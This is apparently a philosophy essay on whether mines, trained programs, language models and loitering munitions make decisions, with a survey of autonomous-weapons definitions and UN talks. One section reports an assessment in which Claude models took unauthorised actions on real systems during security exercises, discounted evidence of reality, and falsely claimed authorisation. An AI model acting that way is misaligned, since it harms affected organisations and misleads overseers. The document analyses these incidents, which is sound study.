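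### The mine and the people who set it

For the depth-fused mine, the variables are the crew's setting, the depth of the explosion and the damage to the submarine. Suppose submarines start running at 60 metres, where an explosion at 30 metres would not damage them. A mine set for 30 metres will still explode at 30 metres. If somebody tells the crew, they will set the next one for 60. Only the crew's policy changes, so the decision node belongs at the setting. Japanese crews did much the same in 1943, after the press reported that their depth charges were exploding too shallow.

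We get the same answer if we disconnect the action from its effects. The crew change the setting when they get news about the submarines' depth because they want to damage the submarines. If they knew that their charges contained sand instead of explosive, the news would give them no reason to change it.

Comparing the mine with the crew seems fair even though nobody can tell the mine anything, because the test seems largely to detect the difference between informing something and resetting it. Adjusting the mine's spring for 60 metres would reset it by giving it a new policy. A crew who hear that submarines now run at 60 metres still have to work out what to do about it. The test has to include telling the crew, because a crew who never heard the news would go on using the old setting, and a careless experimenter might conclude that they decided nothing.

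The result also depends on what the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if it leaves out the real decision, whatever that decision directly affects will look like a decision. For example, a historian might record how deep submarines ran and how deep the charges exploded, but not mention the crews. In this record, the explosions get deeper once the submarines do, so the depth of the explosion passes the test. This may be partly why it is tempting to say that the mine decides, since the story starts when the charge hits the water and leaves out the people who set it.

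Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables are chosen, but some choices are better than others. Adding the crew corrects the historian's mistake, but adding more detail about the piston would not make the mine respond to the effects of its explosion.

### Who decides when training made the policy?

Suppose a navy uses reinforcement learning to train a program to set the fuse. In a simulation, the program receives a sonar echo and sets a charge for 30 or 60 metres, at first choosing at random. It scores a point for each hit, and each hit makes it more likely to use the same setting after a similar echo. If simulated submarines with faint echoes are usually at 30 metres, the program ends up choosing 30 whenever the echo is faint. If they had usually been at 60, the same training would have led it to choose 60.

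The navy then freezes the program, so that it stops learning, and installs it on a ship. Real submarines with faint echoes turn out to run at 60 metres. The program keeps choosing 30 metres and missing.

By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the training process is an agent, but the frozen policy generally isn't. Similarly, they say a thermostat connected to a cooler doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. However, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) notes that the causal structure a learning algorithm optimises may differ from the true one. The navy's training made the program good at hitting submarines in a simulation, which may not match the real world.

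Calling the training process the decider is odd. Training ended before the ship met any submarine, so at most it settled what to do about faint echoes in general, much as Edward Briney settled what would happen to anyone who opened the bedroom door. There was also never an open question in the full sense during training, because the process only made some settings more likely and others less likely. If training decides, natural selection seems to decide too, since Venus flytraps would presumably have evolved different thresholds if raindrops had been nutritious.

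The people involved are not obviously the deciders either. They chose the simulation and the scoring, but none of them chose 30 metres for faint echoes. A person makes the firing rule for a spring gun and the device applies it, whereas here much of the rule came from training.

Both the training and the policy probably made selections, in the functional sense. Training selected the policy, and the policy selects a setting for each echo. In Dretske's terms, the echo is the triggering cause of the setting and the training is a structuring cause. The depth-fused mine's crew play the same role as the training, except that they meant the charge to explode at 30 metres, while the people who trained the program only meant it to score well.

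### Frozen but still adjusting

A system with a frozen policy can still change its behaviour. Suppose the navy trains another program that also receives the results of earlier charges in the same hunt. The program learns to try 60 metres after two misses at 30, and the navy then freezes it too. When faint echoes come from 60 metres, the program misses twice at 30 and then switches to 60, although it has learned nothing since training ended.

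Whether this program passes the test depends on what counts as its policy. Its setting for faint echoes changed because of its effects, but its whole rule, "use 30, but switch after two misses", stayed the same. It seems better to say that the program passes, because if having an unchanging rule disqualified it, a human crew would fail too. In principle, one enormous, unchanging rule could map everything the crew have ever seen and heard to what they do next. But the program passes only narrowly, because all it can do is switch between two settings when it misses, while a crew could cope with changes that nobody had prepared them for.

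Developers usually freeze a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, before they release it, but its output still depends on everything in the conversation so far. Someone can therefore tell the model in plain words that its actions now have a different effect, just as someone could tell the crew. Researchers can then check whether it acts differently.

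### Device or agent?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had earlier proposed a way to classify a system just by watching it. The method compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device explanation is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly does whatever best achieves it. An observer first treats the two kinds as equally probable, then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to favour whichever made the observed behaviour more likely.

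One example is a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. If the triangle is described as a device, it can respond only to its last move and to what is in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. If it is described as an agent, it has one of only four possible goals, one for reaching each balloon.

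Suppose the red balloon is six squares to the right of a triangle and six squares up, across open ground, and the other balloons are well off to one side. The triangle might go right, up, right, up until it arrives, or it might make the same twelve moves in an irregular order. Both routes are as short as possible, so the goal of reaching the red balloon explains them equally well. But the regular route also fits a simple device rule, which is to go up after moving right and right after moving up. By Orseau and colleagues' formulas, if the triangle starts from rest, the odds are nearly six to one that the regular route comes from a device. For one irregular order, the odds are about 26 to one that the route comes from an agent.

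Orseau and colleagues think a thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as a mechanism is about as simple as describing it as something with a goal. The part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that proposes a move for each position is far from the borderline. A mechanical description of it would be a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

The two approaches give different results for the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves, which is a frozen policy. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, it would keep proposing the same moves and fail Kenton and colleagues' test. Orseau and colleagues' comparison can show that something has shaped a system's behaviour to suit a goal, but not whether the system still responds to what the goal requires, which seems closer to deciding. Moving the red balloon would help an experimenter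 find out whether the triangle responds in this way.

Kenton and colleagues add that the comparison uses only what a system actually does, so it may misclassify a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly as an agent. It also has little evidence to use when a system has few possible behaviours. The depth-fused mine has very few, but its record still favours the device explanation. Most of the Royal Navy's depth charges in the First World War hit nothing, which "it explodes at its set depth" predicts much better than "it wants to sink submarines".

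### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A language model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing each model's score with the best that the same model could have managed:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (full-ability score − random score)

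For example, suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Its towers average 17 centimetres, but would average 15 if it chose blocks at random and 18 if it fully used its abilities. It therefore achieves 2 of the 3 centimetres it could gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. A less able model that averaged 16 centimetres would score 1 if that were the most it could manage.

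The simulated blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements had a typical error of 10 per cent. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of a single block. The researchers used its errors there to simulate, 10,000 times, how good a tower it could have chosen. In other tasks, models divided the blocks into two towers of similar height, and sometimes had to build them while 20 per cent of their moves went wrong at random.

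Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. Most scored below 1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. All the models took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only the start of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still much worse than what it could have built.

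These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The measure also covers only the goal in the instructions, and the researchers note that developers may also have trained a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short. A high score is no evidence that a system decides anything, because a good depth fuse would score a perfect 1 at exploding at 30 metres by making full use of its only ability.

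Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to testing whether a frozen model responds to the effects of its actions. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move one step at a time across a grid to a goal square, with the whole layout shown as text. Some grids contained a key.

| Grid | Use of the key | Runs in which the model picked it up |
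|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Opens the door | 100% |
| No door | None | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with the key on one | None | 67% |

The fall from 100 to 17 per cent suggests that the model mostly fetched the key to open the door. This isn't conclusive, because removing the door also changed what the model saw. A stricter experiment would keep the layout the same and tell the model that the door was already unlocked. The 67 per cent suggests that the model also favoured keys when it had no good reason to, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games. Like the shopper with the soup cans, it had equally good options, and it favoured the key much as people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments favoured the right-most object.

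Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The maps were blurry, but they usually placed the model and its goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Many of its mistakes may therefore have come from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal.

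Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned in text, and 66 per cent afterwards. We would expect this if the reasoning determined the move, but any calculation might be easier to read when it is nearly finished. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes find. Activity can track a choice without being needed to make it, as with the neurons in the monkey's brain. When the researchers altered the model's activity directly, its moves changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once.

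Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse heading for some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its route through a maze may fit all three goals. If the maze contains no cheese, no route is better than wandering at random, so comparing the mouse's behaviour with the best possible behaviour can't show whether it wants cheese. In their view, a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

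There is often no single correct description of a goal, as the torpedo that hit a decoy showed. But this doesn't make it equally uncertain whether a system has a goal at all. The mine fires at the same depth whether we describe its target as submarines, enemy submarines or ships in general, and whether or not exploding at that depth would hit any of them. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, changed what it did about the key.

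### What it takes to discount evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models took unauthorised actions on other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Anthropic identifies two faults. One is "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real. The other is "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task.

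An action's effects depend on whether the surroundings are real, since the same command can be harmless in a simulation and harmful outside it. Anthropic reran two of the models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from points in the original records after changing the evidence they saw. This is roughly Kenton and colleagues' experiment on frozen models.

| Model | What the researchers added | Reruns in which the model went ahead |
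|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that it was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Signs that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

The signs of reality made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that the system might be real (the share of reruns rose from about 11 to 88 per cent), but it went ahead just as often. Even after the flat statement, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22 per cent of reruns. Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was real, but it assumed the exercise allowed it to act there.

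Both models therefore changed their behavior in response to some things and not others. A system can ignore possible harm and still make decisions. An arsonist who would burn down a house whether or not anyone was inside still decides to burn it down. An influence diagram of his decision would not include the occupants' safety among his utilities.

A model can only *discount* evidence that it could have read correctly. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could do so by showing separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1 per cent that way during the incident. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers asked the copies directly, and nobody had asked Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 had described 72 per cent as part of a simulation, so it apparently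 failed to use an ability it had, like the models that could measure blocks carefully but didn't.

If a depth-fused mine explodes beside a friendly submarine, it hasn't discounted evidence that the submarine was friendly, because it can't detect submarines. But engineers could build a listening mine that, once its first few samples favoured a warship, gave less weight to any that favoured a fishing boat. The same sounds in a different order could then lead to a different result, and it would be fair to say that the mine had discounted the later ones. A system that weighs evidence can therefore discount it in this thin sense without having a mind.

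Recklessness requires more, because a reckless person recognises a risk and goes ahead anyway. Anthropic is cautious about what its models recognised. In July it reported that they seemed to believe their targets were part of a simulation, but it now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its tools for reading the models' internal activity gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements didn't match its internal state. A flat statement deterred Mythos 5, which is better evidence that it could treat harm as a reason to stop, something the mine cannot do.

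In another incident, an unnamed research model recognised that one of its targets was a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original stop may have been chance. Chance doesn't make something a decision, as the example of the mine with a speck of radioactive material showed. But when the researchers added a statement to the model's reasoning that the situation was real, it stopped every time, and when they made the company look fictional, it never stopped. These different responses are much better evidence of a decision than the original stop.

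Unlike the mine and the monkey, these models can give reasons when asked. Opus 4.7 said in 75 per cent of its answers that it had authorisation, but when the researchers asked who had given it, the model said every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 sometimes said that there was a small chance of real harm. When the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew that statement in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. Anthropic, not the model, had to notify the organisations affected.

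## A weapon that hunts for radars: the rules on autonomous weapons and the objection to machines deciding who dies

The program that set a ship's fuses was imaginary, but armed forces have had weapons that search for their own targets since at least the early 1990s. One is the Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries. A loitering munition is a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives at it and explodes. Before launch, the Harpy's users set the area it will patrol and load a library of radar signals. The drone compares each transmission it detects with the library, and when it finds a match, it attacks the source without needing anyone's approval.

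Many people object to such weapons because they think a machine must never decide who dies. The Harpy is a good test of that objection because it does more than a mine but works fairly simply. Its target library also contains no descriptions of people. It selects a transmitter, and the radar's crew die because they are next to it.

### What the Harpy adds to a mine

The CAPTOR mine also compared signals with a stored pattern and released a torpedo that homed in on the source. But it had to wait for a submarine to come close, whereas the Harpy flies in search of radars. Suppose a drone of this kind flies for two hours at 180 kilometres per hour and can detect radars within 20 kilometres on either side. On a straight course it would search 14,400 square kilometres, while a mine that detects vessels within one kilometre covers about three. But the mine may stay active for six months, while the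 drone runs out of fuel within hours. The drone's users therefore have to know what is in a large area that day, whereas the mine's users have to know what will pass through a small area over the following months.

Covering more ground doesn't bring a weapon closer to deciding anything, since a mine that breaks loose and drifts also covers a lot of sea. Choosing among several targets seems more relevant. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, defines selecting as choosing between alternatives, which requires several candidates, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision that prefers some and sets others aside.

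The depth-fused mine never has any candidate targets. CAPTOR had them, but generally one at a time, and it attacked the first that fitted. If a long-range and a short-range radar, both in the Harpy's library, are transmitting when it arrives, it can attack only one because it has a single warhead. If its program ranks long-range radars higher, it will attack the long-range one, which is a selection in Sari's comparative sense. But if only one radar is transmitting, the Harpy does no more selecting than CAPTOR did.

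On the six tests, the Harpy does about as well as CAPTOR and its torpedo did together. It has several possible outputs and can tell one type of radar from another, though not a radar in a field from the same radar beside a school. It corrects its course towards its target. A ranking of radars counts as weighing only in a weak sense, because the people who wrote the ranking did the weighing. It fails the adaptation test, because if the enemy left old transmitters on as bait, it would keep diving at them until its users changed the library. It can't answer for what it does. As with CAPTOR, no question about what to do remains open, because its users settled that beforehand.

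### How governments define autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classes a weapon system as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once someone has activated it. "Engage" here means attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* concludes that the Harpy arguably qualifies.

The directive contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. One formation of enemy tanks could be such a group. An example in Just Security shows how quickly the limits of that selection can become unclear. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the drones may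 hunt for the tanks one by one, and whether the commander's original choice still covers those attacks.

CAPTOR fits the directive's definition as well as the Harpy does, but the directive exempts mines. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same definition but draws the opposite conclusion about mines. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force in response to what its sensors detect and on the basis of a generalised target profile. The ICRC lists mines, some loitering munitions and the guns that defend ships against missiles as weapons that already work this way, and calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The depth-fused mine probably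 falls outside this definition, because it has a sensor but no target profile.

Britain used to set a much higher standard. A 2017 Ministry of Defence document defined autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". For instance, an officer might tell such a system to keep a convoy from reaching a bridge, and it would work out that blocking the road was enough. Congressional Research Service (2021), a briefing for the US Congress, noted that some parties to the international talks also had in mind weapons capable of human-level cognition.

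A weapon that understood an officer's purpose and worked out how to serve it would come close to deciding in the full sense. The old British definition and the American one therefore differ in much the same way as the two senses of "decision". The British definition excluded every weapon then in service, and the same document declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the wording so it could say this. A less strict text replaced that wording in 2022.

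### What the United Nations talks produced

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty for about a decade. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. The report includes a definition of autonomous weapons, which the group calls a characterisation.

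An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It added that a system still counts if an operator sets its target parameters. The adopted wording, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without such intervention, and adds the phrase "in a way that results in loss of life".

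Hours before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood this text. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows, and that what a weapon was designed to do is irrelevant. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. So the Harpy counts because its explosion can kill the radar's crew, even though its makers designed it to destroy equipment.

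The chair also distinguished two ways of directing a weapon. Its users may determine a specific group of targets, such as a formation they have identified, or they may give it a category and leave it to determine which members to attack. In the second case, the weapon counts as autonomous. Edward Briney used the second method when he wired his shotgun to shoot whoever opened the bedroom door, and the Harpy's users do so when they load the library.

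Here is how the four definitions seem to apply to the Harpy and three of the mines.

| Definition | Harpy | CAPTOR | Contact mine | Depth-fused mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Yes | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| ICRC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Britain (2017) | No | No | No | No |
| UN expert group (2026) | Yes | Probably | Unclear | No |

The contact mine is unclear under the UN definition because it is hard to say whether a bent horn "identifies" a ship.

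Just Security describes the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out an entire attack alone, although its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each target. Just Security infers that a weapon is autonomous partly because people choose to let it act alone. The chair's reading emphasizes capability, which has the odd result that the Altius would be autonomous whatever its users chose. The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, looked at use when it held that a credit score can be a decision because banks rely on it. For regulating weapons, the chair's approach is probably safer, since an army can change its policy overnight without outsiders knowing.

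Several governments and campaigners thought the final report was weaker than the drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for changes that removed mentions of predictability, reliability, explainability and ethical considerations. The final report still affirms that the law requires human control and judgement, but Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that this doesn't mean constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Under that reading, the report doesn't require anyone to decide on each attack.

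The treaty's Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

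### Definitions that are too broad or too demanding

Lundgren and Wood think the "select and engage" definition is far too broad. It covers landmines, missile interceptors and arguably a chatbot that picks out foreign voters and posts propaganda at them. Read literally, it even includes attack dogs and human soldiers, who select and engage targets without further input. Yet it excludes a temporarily broken weapon, because that weapon can't select anything until it is repaired. They find the UN group's definition too broad as well, since a system that only shoots down missiles can kill people if the wreckage lands on them.

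Their example of a demanding definition comes from Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who published a comparison of official definitions in 2022 and then proposed their own. Taddeo and Blanchard define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can at least "change its own internal states to achieve a given goal" in changing surroundings without another agent stepping in. Its users must deploy it to exert physical force, and it must be able to identify, select or attack a target by itself.

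Lundgren and Wood object that the definition applies only to science fiction, because an agent, properly speaking, can take responsibility for its choices. They also point out that a drone carrying missiles would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its users sent it out only to observe. Their main complaint is that the definition isn't neutral, because it would make every autonomous weapon illegal before any debate began. A weapon that rewrites its own program can't undergo the testing that the law requires.

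That complaint seems to misread the definition. Taddeo and Blanchard write that an autonomous weapon *may* also be able to change its rules for moving from one state to another, so learning in the field is optional. They do require a change of internal state, but a mine that counts ships meets that requirement each time one passes. If "agent" has the undemanding meaning computer scientists give it, their definition may be nearly as broad as the one it was meant to improve on.

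Lundgren and Wood propose a base definition to which lawyers or engineers can add what they need, such as whether a weapon targets people or objects. It covers "machine-based" weapons that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. The term "machine-based" solves the problem of the attack dog by excluding it, but the dog is the only weapon on the list, apart from the soldier, with a good claim to decide whom it attacks. The definition is meant to group weapons that need similar rules, and it may do that well, but belonging to such a group is no evidence that a weapon makes decisions.

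### A dilemma for the objection

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that it is morally wrong for people to give an automated process the authority to start using lethal force. He compares killing in war with a court case, in which the accused is entitled to have a person consider the evidence, however accurate a machine's verdicts might be.

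This objection faces a dilemma. In the functional sense, the Harpy decides which radar to destroy. But CAPTOR decided which vessels to attack in the same sense, as did Second World War mines that responded to some ships and not others. Anyone who objects to the Harpy on this ground has to object to those mines too, and can't claim that autonomous weapons raise a new problem. In the full sense, the Harpy decides nothing, so the objection to machines deciding who dies doesn't apply to it.

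In his book *Killer Robots* (2009), the political scientist Armin Krishnan offers a way out of the first half of the dilemma by contrasting a mine, which can kill, with a robot, which can decide to kill. It is hard to find a difference that puts all the mines on one side and all the robots on the other, although most people would probably agree with him. If deciding means telling targets apart, the CAPTOR mine belongs with the robots. Deciding could instead mean recognising a target and still being able to hold back because the attack would be wrong, but then the Harpy belongs with the mines. Only much more capable machines would meet that definition, perhaps including the language models that stopped when someone told them their target was real. An objection limited to those machines would not cover most of the weapons that campaigners want to restrict.

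Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes the Altius, uses mines to argue for autonomous weapons. In public talks he has said there is no moral high ground in a landmine that can't tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. Since armies already use weapons that kill without anyone choosing the victim, he would rather they used intelligent ones. This is a good argument against someone who accepts such mines but rejects a drone that tells targets apart better, and Sauer's imagined anti-tank mine with a camera supports it. But it is weak against someone who rejects both. It also assumes that the alternative is a less intelligent weapon, when it might be a soldier with a missile who can see the bus.

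Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser accept the second half of the dilemma and base an objection on it. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they think that even if a machine made exactly the choices a good soldier would, something would still be wrong, because the machine would not make them for the right reasons. They compare the machine to a racist who joins a just war for the pleasure of killing people he hates. He attacks only legitimate targets, yet most of us would be disturbed to have him in the army.

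The comparison is of limited help because the racist disturbs us by having bad reasons, while a Harpy has no reasons at all. A bullet has none either, but nobody objects to that, because the person who fired it had reasons for shooting at that target. So the Harpy's lack of reasons matters only if no person has the reasons required for the attack.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, questions whether human soldiers have them either. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who perceives the battlefield accurately and thinks calmly before shooting. Heller draws on decades of psychological research to show that no such soldier exists, because real soldiers are tired, frightened and angry, and see what they expect to see.

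This is a strong reply to the claim that people will make better choices than machines, since that claim depends on how well each performs. It is weaker against Asaro, who would want a person to consider the case even if the person often got it wrong. Similarly, few defendants would give up their trial on hearing that judges are harsher before lunch. Still, Heller's evidence shows that having a person there guarantees less than critics suppose. A soldier who fires at a shape in the dark within half a second has barely considered anything, and the officers in Wood's example approve whatever their software recommends.

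### When no person decides on the attack

Critics can restate the objection without claiming that the machine decides anything. They can object that no human decided the Harpy should attack this radar at this moment. The ICRC argues this way in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, where its adviser Neil Davison explains that the person who activates such a weapon doesn't know specifically what it will strike, or precisely where or when. The vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. Davison is concerned about losing human judgement, which can happen whether or not the weapon has any judgement of its own.

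The restatement avoids both halves of the dilemma because it is about people. It is also close to what the California judges said about a pistol wired to a garage door. But it has to require that someone decide on each attack rather than each death, because an artillery crew that shells a barracks doesn't decide on the death of each soldier inside.

Someone could reply that the commander who sent the Harpy to destroy radars in that area decided on the attack. Sari divides the task of checking a target into gathering information, judging how reliable it is, determining whether a thing of this kind is a lawful target, and picking out the individual thing. With the Harpy, people determine in advance that radars of a certain type are lawful targets, and the drone picks out the individual radar. So it is misleading to ask whether the person or the machine selected the target, because each did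 part of the selecting.

Lawyers disagree about whether people can complete the required legal checks before launch. The ICRC holds that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and for as long as it is active. Sari argues that this can't fully meet the legal duty, which is to check the actual object under attack, because nobody knows which object that is until the weapon finds it. If he is right, some checking must happen after launch, and the machine may have to do it.

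How much this matters depends on what the category leaves out. The ICRC calls warships and military radars military objectives "by nature", because they are nearly always lawful targets. A commander who could see each enemy radar before the Harpy struck would seldom want to call off the attack, though he might if children were playing beside it. A bus, however, may carry troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, and it looks the same both times. People are even harder to target by category, because a soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes an unlawful target within seconds.

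### Whether the restatement condemns mines

The restatement applies to contact mines and CAPTOR at least as much as to the Harpy. Nobody decides to attack the particular ship that strikes a contact mine, and the crew may have laid the mine months earlier. A critic who wanted to condemn the Harpy but not mines would need a further reason.

The ICRC describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons without asking whether they make decisions, and it cites the harm they have done as evidence of what to expect from newer autonomous weapons. It also treats the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines as a model. That treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses nearly the same wording, proposing a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence,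 proximity or contact of one or more persons".

But the ICRC wants to ban only two kinds of weapon that strike without a human decision about the attack: those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Armed forces could use the rest only against objects that are military objectives by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area, away from civilians and with some means of switching them off. A Harpy over a battlefield could meet these conditions, and so could an anti-ship mine that recognised warships and disabled itself after a month, but a CAPTOR still listening on the seabed after the war had ended could not.

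So the ICRC treats the lack of a human decision as a serious drawback that calls for strict limits, but rules a weapon out only when another factor is also present. This is more defensible than requiring a person to decide on each attack. It also resembles the law's older approach to mines at sea. The Hague Convention of 1907 allowed anchored contact mines only if they became harmless when they broke loose, and unanchored ones only if they became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control.

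Some people who worry about autonomous weapons don't accept what that worry implies for mines. The Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force exempts mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty against anti-personnel mines in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian invasion. A government may think such a danger outweighs the objection to mines, but it would then have to accept that a similar danger could outweigh the objection to autonomous drones, which is roughly what Luckey says.

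The restated objection does not apply to the depth-fused mine, even though the mine seemed to explode without anyone choosing the moment. Its crew believe that a submarine is below them and decide to attack it, and the charge explodes within seconds at the depth they set. They could be wrong about the submarine, as an artillery crew could be wrong about a barracks. But they have almost no time to learn anything that would change their minds before the charge explodes, whereas a hospital ship might come past a contact mine months after a crew lays it.
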